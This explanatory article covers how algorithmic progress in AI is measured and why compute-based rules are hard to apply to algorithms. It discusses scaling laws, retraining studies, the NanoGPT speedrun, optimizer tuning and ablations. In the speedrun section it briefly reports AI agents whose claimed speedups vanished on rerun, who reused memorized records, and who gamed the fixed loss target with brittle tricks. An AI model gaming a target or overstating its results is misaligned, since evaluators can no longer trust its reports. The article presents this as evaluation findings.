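# Measuring algorithmic progress in AI, and why algorithms are hard to regulate by number

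## Algorithmic progress and the units used to measure it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the fall over time in the computation developers need to train a system to a given level of performance, with hardware quality held fixed. Along with better chips and more spending on them, it accounts for much of the growth in what AI systems can do. It can come from a new network design, a better training procedure or better data. The research institute Epoch AI counts all three on *AI software progress*, a page collecting its work on the subject, and notes that people often call the combination "algorithmic progress" even though it includes data.

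Researchers can count chips and spending fairly easily, but they usually infer the contribution of algorithms from the growth in AI capability that extra computation does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this method to the way economists estimate productivity, which is to subtract the contributions of extra labour and capital from the growth in output and credit the rest to technology. Both methods have the same weakness, since any error in the other quantities ends up in the remainder.

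### Training a model and counting the operations

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. During training, a computer runs the model over existing text, compares those probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Developers now repeat this over trillions of tokens. This first stage, which uses general text, is called pretraining. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

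The unit of account is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the estimate that nearly everyone still uses. When a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so another 4. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute is therefore

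C ≈ 6 × N × D

Qwen3-8B, for example, is an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists the same figure in a table of open models.

The estimate is rough. It leaves out some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Kaplan and colleagues judged this computation small for the models they studied, while *ScAn-Bench* (2026) includes it in its own formula. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only the active ones. These issues are minor compared with the other uncertainties in this field.

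### Loss, benchmarks and scaling laws

Performance can be measured by loss or by a benchmark. Loss is closer to the training process. It is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, and a probability of one quarter gives about 1.39. Lower is better, but the average can't reach zero because text can't be predicted perfectly. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the score is usually the share that the model gets right. Benchmarks are closer to what people care about, but scores can't rise much further once models answer nearly every question correctly.

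A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts loss from training compute, model size or data. Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. On that curve, doubling compute lowers loss by about 3%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by about 11%.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) revised the advice on how to spend a given budget, concluding that developers should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Its fitted curve, known as the Chinchilla law after the model that came with it, has the form

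L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is a floor on the loss. The second shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. If developers divide their compute between model size and data so as to minimize loss, the loss depends on compute alone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, rearrange the formula to show that reaching a loss L takes about 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5 FLOP. With 10^24 FLOP, a model can reach a loss of about 1.91.

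### A better method as a curve shifted to the left

On a plot of capability against training compute, the curve for a given training method rises. A better method reaches every level of capability with less compute, so its curve lies to the left of the old one, and the width of the gap is the efficiency gain. Epoch AI uses this picture in a February 2026 newsletter essay and warns that the two curves need not be parallel.

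Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned the gap into a number, the compute-equivalent gain. They wanted to compare improvements that other researchers had reported on quite different benchmarks, where five points on one test may mean more than five points on another. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C by the old method.
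2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same C plus the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match that second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a new training method cuts the compute needed to reach a given result by a factor of 3. A run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method then matches a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP with the old one, and the new method can match the old method's 10^24 FLOP result with about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. On the Chinchilla curve, tripling the compute from 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss only from about 1.91 to about 1.88. That difference looks negligible, but people can picture three times as much compute and estimate what it would cost, which is a large part of the appeal of compute as a common unit.

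Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this gain, so 3 × 10^24 in the example. Some writers use the term more broadly, in a sense that doesn't isolate algorithms. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also includes better hardware and growing investment, and arrives at growth of about 10× a year.

### From halving times to yearly factors

Studies often report progress as a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. The compute needed falls each year by a factor of 2^(12/months). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a halving time of about eight months for language models, or a factor of about 2.8 a year. Its 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months converts to yearly factors from about 64 down to 1.5, which makes the uncertainty easier to see.

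| Halving time | Fall in one year | Fall in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 22 months | 1.5× | 7× |
| 16 months | 1.7× | 13× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 180× |
| 6 months | 4× | 1,000× |
| 2 months | 64× | 1 billion× |

A total gain of R over t years is equivalent to a yearly gain of R^(1/t). Small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.83 a year and about 33,000 over ten years. Rounding the yearly factor up to 3 raises the ten-year total to about 59,000.

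Converting figures to the same unit does not make them measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known halving times: 8 months, estimated by Ho and colleagues for training compute; 6 months, a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic; and 7½ months, derived from the prices of open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns against a similar comparison, between the training compute needed to reach a fixed image-recognition target and the price of running a language model at a fixed benchmark score.

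### What a measurement has to fix in advance

Anyone who wants a number for algorithmic progress has to make at least five choices, and each can change the answer a lot.

The measured gain depends on the target, which may be a particular loss or a score on a particular benchmark. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the training that produced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built to follow instructions, gave a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some other language benchmarks, and no gain on many more. There is no sensible way to average these into a single efficiency figure for the technique.

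The measured gain also depends on the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers (the transformer is the network design behind current language models), each trained with more compute than the last. For the same models, the compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, the design that transformers displaced, but stays at 2×, a growth rate of zero, when measured against ordinary transformers.

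This can happen because gains may depend on scale, meaning the amount of compute at which the methods are compared. In the same researchers' experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. They therefore define the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single multiplier describes the improvement if f is constant, but if f grows with C, a developer who only uses more compute each year will appear to have found better algorithms each year.

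Whether to count better data as algorithmic progress depends on the purpose of the measurement. It probably belongs in a measure of the compute needed for a result, but may not belong in a measure of progress in published algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, trained small models on combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a gain of 12.0× and the newer model designs 3.7×. The experiment had to use benchmark scores because loss on a fixed text is not a fair measure for models trained on different texts. Including data therefore limits which performance targets can be used.

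Measurements of algorithmic progress also differ in which computation they count. Ho and colleagues took the simplest option and counted only pretraining. For reinforcement learning, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a pass through the model to generate each answer, a pass through a reference copy, and the usual training compute, which comes to roughly 10 FLOP per parameter for every generated token instead of 6. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, complicates the count further. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That is a gain of more than thirtyfold if only DistilBERT's own training is counted, but including BERT's training brings the total to 103% of the original compute, which is no saving.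 Either figure can be right, depending on whether the teacher would have been trained anyway.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Distillation also illustrates the difference between catch-up progress and frontier progress, which a single rate of progress obscures. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to repeat a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities that no model had before. Epoch AI gives the example of a world where the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP. Distillation from that model would let others approach its abilities with far less compute, but it would not let anyone with 10^25 FLOP exceed them.

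Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes a related distinction in a model of automated AI research. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do at all. He counts the compute used to run models, so the two distinctions do not match exactly. He objects to standard growth models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is implausible, then many copies of a weaker system cannot replace a stronger one either, and a fast rate of catch-up is by itself weak evidence about progress at the frontier. Catch-up may be the more urgent concern for policy, though, because it determines how many people can reproduce a dangerous capability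 once it exists.

### Why policymakers want the number

Several AI rules apply to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. Training compute is a practical measure because it combines model size and data into one number that is "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", according to the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

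But if each FLOP achieves more every year, a fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of capability every year. At 3× a year, a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, well under the threshold. Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, and lists "algorithmic improvements" as one reason. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that lowering the threshold works only for a while, because dangerous training runs would eventually fit on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. How long that takes depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The compute required falls a thousandfold in a little over six years at 3× a year, and in less than two years at 60×. Published estimates of the rate range from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

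Governments could try to regulate algorithms themselves, although many people who work on AI governance consider them harder to control than compute. A law might, for instance, require a licence to publish any training method with a compute-equivalent gain above 2. To apply that threshold, a regulator would need to know what the method is compared with, on which test, at what scale, with whose data, and which computation is counted. Regulating algorithms by number would require measurements that settle these questions well enough for two competent laboratories, given the same method, to agree on whether it exceeds the threshold.

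## Retraining old models: how much cheaper the same result has become

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to reproduce a years-old model's result with newer methods and compare the computing power each took. Researchers don't have to extrapolate a curve or guess what a company did in private, and anyone with the code and hardware can check their work. But they have to choose which old result to reproduce, and they have to test the old method as fairly as the new one.

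### AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute

The best-known early measurement comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their target was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, took openly available versions of later classifiers and counted the compute each one needed to reach that accuracy:

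compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same result, because it required 22 times fewer epochs (passes through the training images) and half as many operations in each. The compute needed halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Moore's law, the historical rate of improvement in chips, would have given 11× over the same period. These figures cover whole training runs, which matters because operations per epoch can be misleading. GoogLeNet, an earlier successor to AlexNet, used more than twice as many operations per epoch but needed so many fewer epochs that it was 4.3 times as efficient overall.

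The 44× figure is sensitive to seemingly minor details. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if its inventors had stopped there, the gain would have been 30×. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, had a larger effect. Most training recipes cut it abruptly at fixed points, and many models reached the target just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown instead lowered it smoothly for every model except AlexNet, which often raised the measured efficiency by 2–4× while barely changing the final accuracy. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from adjusting newer models to a target their designers weren't aiming for.

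The rate also depends on the task. Hernandez and Brown found a similar halving time, 17 months, for a harder ImageNet target. But in machine translation, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months.

They think their method underestimates overall progress because it measures only improvements made after a capability first appears. It leaves out, for example, the advances that made AlexNet possible in 2012. They guess that scaling up DQN, an older game-playing system, to the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human Go players, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, though no one is likely to run that experiment. Retraining studies therefore work well for measuring how much less compute an existing capability needs, but they capture very little of the progress that makes new capabilities possible.

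### GPT-2 for $73

For language models, the favourite old result to reproduce is GPT-2. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at $8 an hour per chip, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. Nanochat is the researcher Andrej Karpathy's open project for training small language models cheaply. Its leaderboard records how long a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips needs to beat GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. Karpathy got this down to about three hours, costing $73. The cost fell roughly 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months.

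A price in dollars includes hardware, so the 600× is not a measure of algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes suggests how it might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | Epoch AI's estimate of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year, over seven years |
| Better learning algorithm, such as network design | 5× | Guess, informed by published experiments |
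| Code better suited to the machine | 2.5× | Guess |
| Better training text | 8× | Guess |

The factors multiply to 600, but that is weak evidence for any one of them. With hardware fixed at 6×, any three factors that multiply to 100 would fit equally well, such as 2×, 5× and 10×. Byrnes describes the split as "something like" the truth and says he didn't check it in detail. On his numbers, everything except hardware improved by a combined factor of about 1.9× a year, and the learning algorithm alone by less than 1.3×.

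The hardware factor is uncertain too. In the 2026 essay *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach compares the rental price and peak speed of a TPU v3 in 2019 with those of an H100 and gets about 11×. Using 11× in place of 6× would cut the remaining 100× to about 55×.

Gundlach also tries to explain the lower cost of an earlier retraining, in which Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 for $672 in 2024. He attributes a reduction of about 10× to hardware and 3× to needing fewer operations, which leaves roughly 2.25× for using the chips more efficiently. But OpenAI never reported how many passes over the training text it used for GPT-2, and published guesses run from 12 to 100. Gundlach assumes 10, partly because 20 would imply that software had become less efficient since 2019. He acknowledges that his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so there may have been no gain in chip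 efficiency.

The repeated passes also make it hard to tell how much better today's training text is. Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion tokens, while the original used roughly 100 billion, but some of those were repeated text. Gundlach suspects that quality alone accounts for a factor of 2–4. Karpathy also compared the models on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, and his model may have done well simply because the educational web pages he trained it on resemble the test.

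### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest hosted by the modded-nanogpt project, avoids the problem by fixing the data. Contestants must use eight H100s to train a network on FineWeb, a collection of web text, until its validation loss (loss on text held back from training) is 3.28 or lower. The target matches Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, and an earlier version of the rules also fixed the model's size at 124 million active parameters. Contestants may change the network design, the training procedure and the low-level code, but not the validation text, which is exactly 10,485,760 tokens long according to *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026).

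The fastest run wins, but timings vary between machines, so contestants first rerun the current record on their own machine and then report how much faster their method is. In one case the record was 86.10 seconds, the contestant's rerun of it took 86.74, and the new method took 86.22. Subtracting the 0.52-second improvement from the old record gave an official record of 85.58 seconds, although no run had finished in that time.

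The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. By January 2025 the record was about 3 minutes, and it stayed near there until July before falling to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and training took 1.43 minutes, as METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI agents, reported in April. That is a 31-fold speedup, and its annual rate depends on when the clock starts:

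| Start of the clock | Speedup by March 2026 | Time taken | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's training in 2019 | 31× | 7 years | about 1.6× |
| First contest entry, May 2024 | 31× | 22 months | about 6.5× |
| Three-minute record, January 2025 | 2.1× | 14 months | about 1.9× |

The 6.5× overstates the rate of invention, because contestants began with a GPT-2-style recipe and spent the first months adding techniques that other researchers had published since 2019. METR classified every record by where its idea came from. Ideas imported directly contributed a 6.7× speedup, adapted ideas 3.0×, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6×. Dating the gain from 2019 spreads it over the years in which people did the work, but the 31× still omits improvements made before the contest. The 2024 starting code already ran much more efficiently than OpenAI's original and used newer data. Gundlach estimates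 that including better data would raise the total to around 300×, or 2.2× a year.

The contest measures training time, but most research on algorithmic progress counts FLOP, so Gundlach had AI coding tools estimate the training FLOP of each record. Time and FLOP fell together, and he attributes only about 1.1× of the whole speedup to anything other than fewer operations. He estimates that the FLOP required fell by a factor of 1.61 a year from 2019.

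The 1.1× looks too low. According to Byrnes's post, moving to a newer version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, alone made the speedrun 9% faster. Contestants have also saved time with lower-precision arithmetic and faster low-level code. Perhaps other changes used the chips less efficiently and cancelled out some of these gains, or perhaps the FLOP estimates are off. The discrepancy doesn't affect the main result much, since even a true value of 1.5× would leave a reduction of about 20× in FLOP.

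Much larger figures for GPT-2 also circulate and are easy to misread. METR's April note cites Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707× speedup since 2019 on fixed hardware, which includes gains from better use of the chips. METR's July follow-up describes roughly the same number as a fall in the compute required. But according to the April note, Whitfill's estimate for FLOP alone is close to Gundlach's, at 1.6–1.7× a year.

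### What a one-percent speedup costs

The July follow-up, by METR (2026), estimates how much human work the speedrun's records took. Two prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were lower than what the contributors remembered. For records since January 2025, this came to about 16 hours for each 1%, which METR rounds to $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before 2025, when contestants were mostly importing known techniques, each 1% cost about $200.

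These numbers are rough and probably too low. They leave out the cost of GPUs and the work of researchers whose papers the contestants drew on. They also leave out background thinking, which one contributor put at about 500 hours over a year, a large amount compared with METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for the entire contest.

The work needed to cut training time by a further 1% stayed surprisingly constant as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. At 16 hours per 1%, halving the training time takes about 1,100 hours, somewhat more than half a year's work for one person. If that is roughly right, the speedrun's yearly rate of improvement mostly reflects how many hours people chose to put in, and there is little reason to expect the same rate from a company with hundreds of researchers.

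METR then compared this with AI agents, language models that write code and run experiments on their own. It gave six models up to about $10,000 each, including GPU time, to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. For each model it calculated an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same speedup. On smaller budgets, the agent would achieve a larger speedup than the human.

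GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent progress disappeared when METR reran their solutions. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 had one of $3,300, with real speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. The speedups are more trustworthy than the dollar figures, which depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. Opus 4.8's horizon is $120 if 1% of human progress costs $1,000, and $14,400 if it costs $10,000.

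METR concludes that agents working alone had barely affected progress on the speedrun. That may already be out of date, since the study did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. People also use agents as assistants, which METR did not test. *Aster* (2026) lists three records that AI systems had contributed to by then, with improvements of 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. In June, Wang (2026) posted that an AI system had cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 3%. It is usually unclear how much human help such systems get. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran coding agents on a version of the contest limited to optimizers, its staff intervened about 100 times.

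The speedrun is also becoming a worse test of AI ability as it becomes better known. When METR started agents from an old record, some of them proposed improvements they had evidently memorized from later records. Other researchers now train agents directly on the task, using past entries as starting points.

### What a small fixed target hides

Some of the agents' solutions would be useful only in this contest. One stopped training as soon as the loss first reached the target, and another froze part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. The contest's maintainer judged both too brittle to accept. Human contestants have the same incentive to tailor their changes to the contest, and Gundlach reports that Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, does not expect some of their changes to work on larger models either.

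Other changes carry over to larger models. Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and others introduced in the speedrun's third record, has since been used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. Gundlach finds that the speedrun's techniques save nearly as much on a model of 1.5 billion parameters as on one of 124 million. But a model of 1.5 billion parameters is still very small, and some innovations matter far more at larger scale.

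A loss of 3.28 on web text also doesn't measure most of what developers have worked on recently. Byrnes lists reinforcement learning for reasoning, image handling, and methods that make very long inputs practical. A 124-million-parameter model could keep getting cheaper to train for years without any of these advances.

### Optimizers and weak baselines

An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. AdamW has been the standard choice for language models for years, though researchers regularly propose replacements. An optimizer can be swapped while everything else stays the same, so optimizers should be among the easiest algorithms to measure. Published papers typically claim that a new one trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast, and one claims 3 times.

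Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested such claims against a properly tuned AdamW. They tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, by varying one setting at a time and keeping any change that helped, until no change did. They then calculated how much more data AdamW would need to match the loss of each of the others.

Most of the claimed gains disappeared against a well-tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in a recipe that many earlier papers had used as their baseline made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters. A new optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed just because its inventors had tuned it and not AdamW. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned version, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best was about 1.1 times as fast. The small improvement in loss did not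 lead to better benchmark scores. In the longest runs, the AdamW model averaged 67.2 across ten tests and the Muon model 67.0.

Several of these optimizers would have reached or passed a licensing threshold of 2× by their inventors' figures, but none would have come close after fair tuning. An inventor could report the tuned comparison to avoid the licence, or the higher figure to attract attention, without falsifying a result.

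The bias can also favour the older method. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) tests a new optimizer on past speedrun records, but contestants had spent months adjusting the other settings in those records to suit Muon. A new method may look worse there than it would if the settings had been tuned for it with similar effort.

AlgoPerf, a public competition, deals with this by setting rules for tuning. Its organizers explained in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) that progress had stalled because there was no convincing way to compare training methods. Contestants may change the training algorithm but not the model or the hardware, and they must state in advance which settings they will search. The organizers allow five attempts per task, then repeat the process five times and take the median.

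*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the first round, which had 18 entries and eight main tasks. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained models about 28% faster on average than a tuned baseline. The winner of a separate category, which allowed no outside tuning, was about 8% faster. No entry was best on every task, and Distributed Shampoo took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation.

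Fair timing was difficult even with these rules. Before the organizers improved their code, the same task could run up to 60% slower in one of the two permitted software libraries than in the other, a bigger gap than that between the winner and the baseline. Scoring everything took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs each. A regulator could copy this protocol, but it would have to pay to test each method it wanted to assess.

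Even with careful tuning, which optimizer wins can depend on whether they are compared by data or by training time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired comparisons using the same amount of data. But AdamW won on language when the two were compared by training time, because the version of Muon in the experiment spent over half of that time on the optimizer's own calculations. Wen and colleagues point to earlier work in which a better implementation kept that overhead below 10%, so AdamW's win may be due more to Muon's implementation than to the method itself.

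A measured gain can also change when the method is later improved. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, revisited the finding that Muon's advantage shrinks to about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. It added a short step that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant during training. With that step, Muon's advantage at the same scale was 20–30%, and it grew with longer training. A regulator who had tested Muon carefully in 2025 and recorded a 1.1× improvement would have been right about that version, but would have had to test again within a year.

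## Controlled experiments on single innovations, and why gains depend on scale

Besides the optimizer, today's language models differ from those of 2012 in their network design, in how they represent word order and in many smaller details. Researchers can test each change by undoing it and measuring how much more compute training then takes. If progress consists of many such changes, their gains should multiply to something near the total, which Ho and colleagues put at about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues ran these tests on small models and could account for less than 100×. Their explanation is that a few changes save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones.

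### Removing one component at a time

They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components for older or alternative ones, a procedure called ablation. They tried several learning rates for each version, then compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. This is an easy target, because it corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 200, whereas a model with a loss of 1.9 gives it about 1 in 7.

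| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization (rescaling the numbers inside the network) before each block of calculations instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD, a simpler and older optimizer | 1.67× |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way of representing word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two versions of the network's non-linear step | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, two formulas for normalization | 1.09× |
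| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

No single change produced a 2× gain. The second-largest gain, from using AdamW instead of SGD, may be partly an artefact of tuning. Gundlach and colleagues cite recent work in which well-tuned SGD performed almost as well as AdamW.

The gains also didn't multiply when combined. The researchers built a "retro" transformer by reverting the normalization, position encoding, non-linear step and learning-rate schedule to roughly their 2017 forms. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. In the same comparison starting from an LSTM, the design that transformers displaced, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

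Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts no longer suit it. Removing one modern component at a time would then exaggerate what each contributed.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The 21.7× already includes a measured gain of about 6× from the LSTM to the retro transformer, so the shortfall in both comparisons comes from the same four later changes. The combined figures come from curves fitted to many training runs, while the one-at-a-time gains come from individual runs. In individual runs, the four changes together gave 2.7× and the whole step from the LSTM gave 5.9×, so 2.7× may be the fairer figure to compare with 3.55×. Some overlap between the changes seems likely, but it could be mild.

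Either way, the gains measured in small models leave most of the 22,000× unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues multiply 7.9× by published estimates for changes they couldn't easily test: about 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total is about 76×, which is still short of 22,000× by a factor of 290.

### How the transformer's advantage grows

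An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. A transformer uses attention to compare each token directly with the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the performance gap between the two designs changes with scale. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, which were released in 2017.

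They subtracted an estimated floor of 1.9 from every loss and fitted a power law to what remained, the excess loss:

| Design | Excess loss falls as |
|---|---|
| LSTM | C^−0.067 |
| Retro transformer | C^−0.089 |
| Modern transformer | C^−0.093 |

Small differences between exponents can have large effects, as some simpler numbers show. Suppose excess loss falls as C^−0.05 with an old method and as C^−0.06 with a new one, and measure compute in multiples of the amount at which the two methods tie. If the old method uses compute C, the new one matches it with compute C′, where

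C′^−0.06 = C^−0.05, so C′ = C^(5/6)

The gain is C/C′, or C^(1/6). It is 1× at the tie, 10× when the old method uses a million times the compute it used at the tie, and 100× at a trillion times. No single number describes the improvement, and a test near the tie would show almost no gain.

With the measured exponents, the same algebra gives a gain that grows roughly as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. At an excess loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3, as in the ablations), the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. At an excess loss of 2.5, which takes an LSTM about 100 times as much compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. Extending the curves to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77×, somewhat more than the 60× that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer.

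The modern and retro transformers have nearly the same exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain between them as constant, which is reasonable within the experiments. But if the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, the gain would grow by a factor of about 1.6 over a 100,000-fold increase in compute, which is more than the 1.33× measured at small scale.

### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

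Another scale-dependent improvement came from correcting a mistake by Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. They recommended growing parameters as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is training compute. The Chinchilla paper recommends growing both in equal proportion. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to several causes, including the small size of the models and the omission of embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary.

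Nobody has to train a model to estimate what the correction was worth. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla curve is true, calculate the loss that results from following Kaplan's advice, and find how much compute the better proportions would need for the same loss. Their formula gives these gains:

| Compute used with Kaplan's proportions | Gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0× |
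| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2× |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18× |

The two recommendations nearly agree around 10^19 FLOP and diverge above it. A regulator who tested the correction at 10^20 FLOP would have measured a gain well below a 2× licensing threshold, though the gain was far larger in the largest training runs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the same pattern explains why the mistake lasted so long, since it made little difference until training runs became huge, and finding it required a series of expensive runs.

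The calculation shows what the correction would have saved a developer who followed Kaplan's advice. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they often don't know which proportions developers used, so the historical gain could be smaller.

### Reconstructing the gains up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues combine these results to estimate how much less compute a 2023 model needed than an LSTM of equal performance. They use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP as the typical compute budget for a notable model that year.

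| Source | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer, with Kaplan's proportions | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply, so a 100× gain counts twice as much as a 10× gain. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total.

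These figures come from the latest version of the paper. The total has changed a good deal between versions, but the share from scale-dependent changes has been much more stable. The conference abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a total of 6,930× over the same period, with close to 90% from scale-dependent changes. An earlier summary, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, gives a share of 91% when extrapolating to the compute of 2025.

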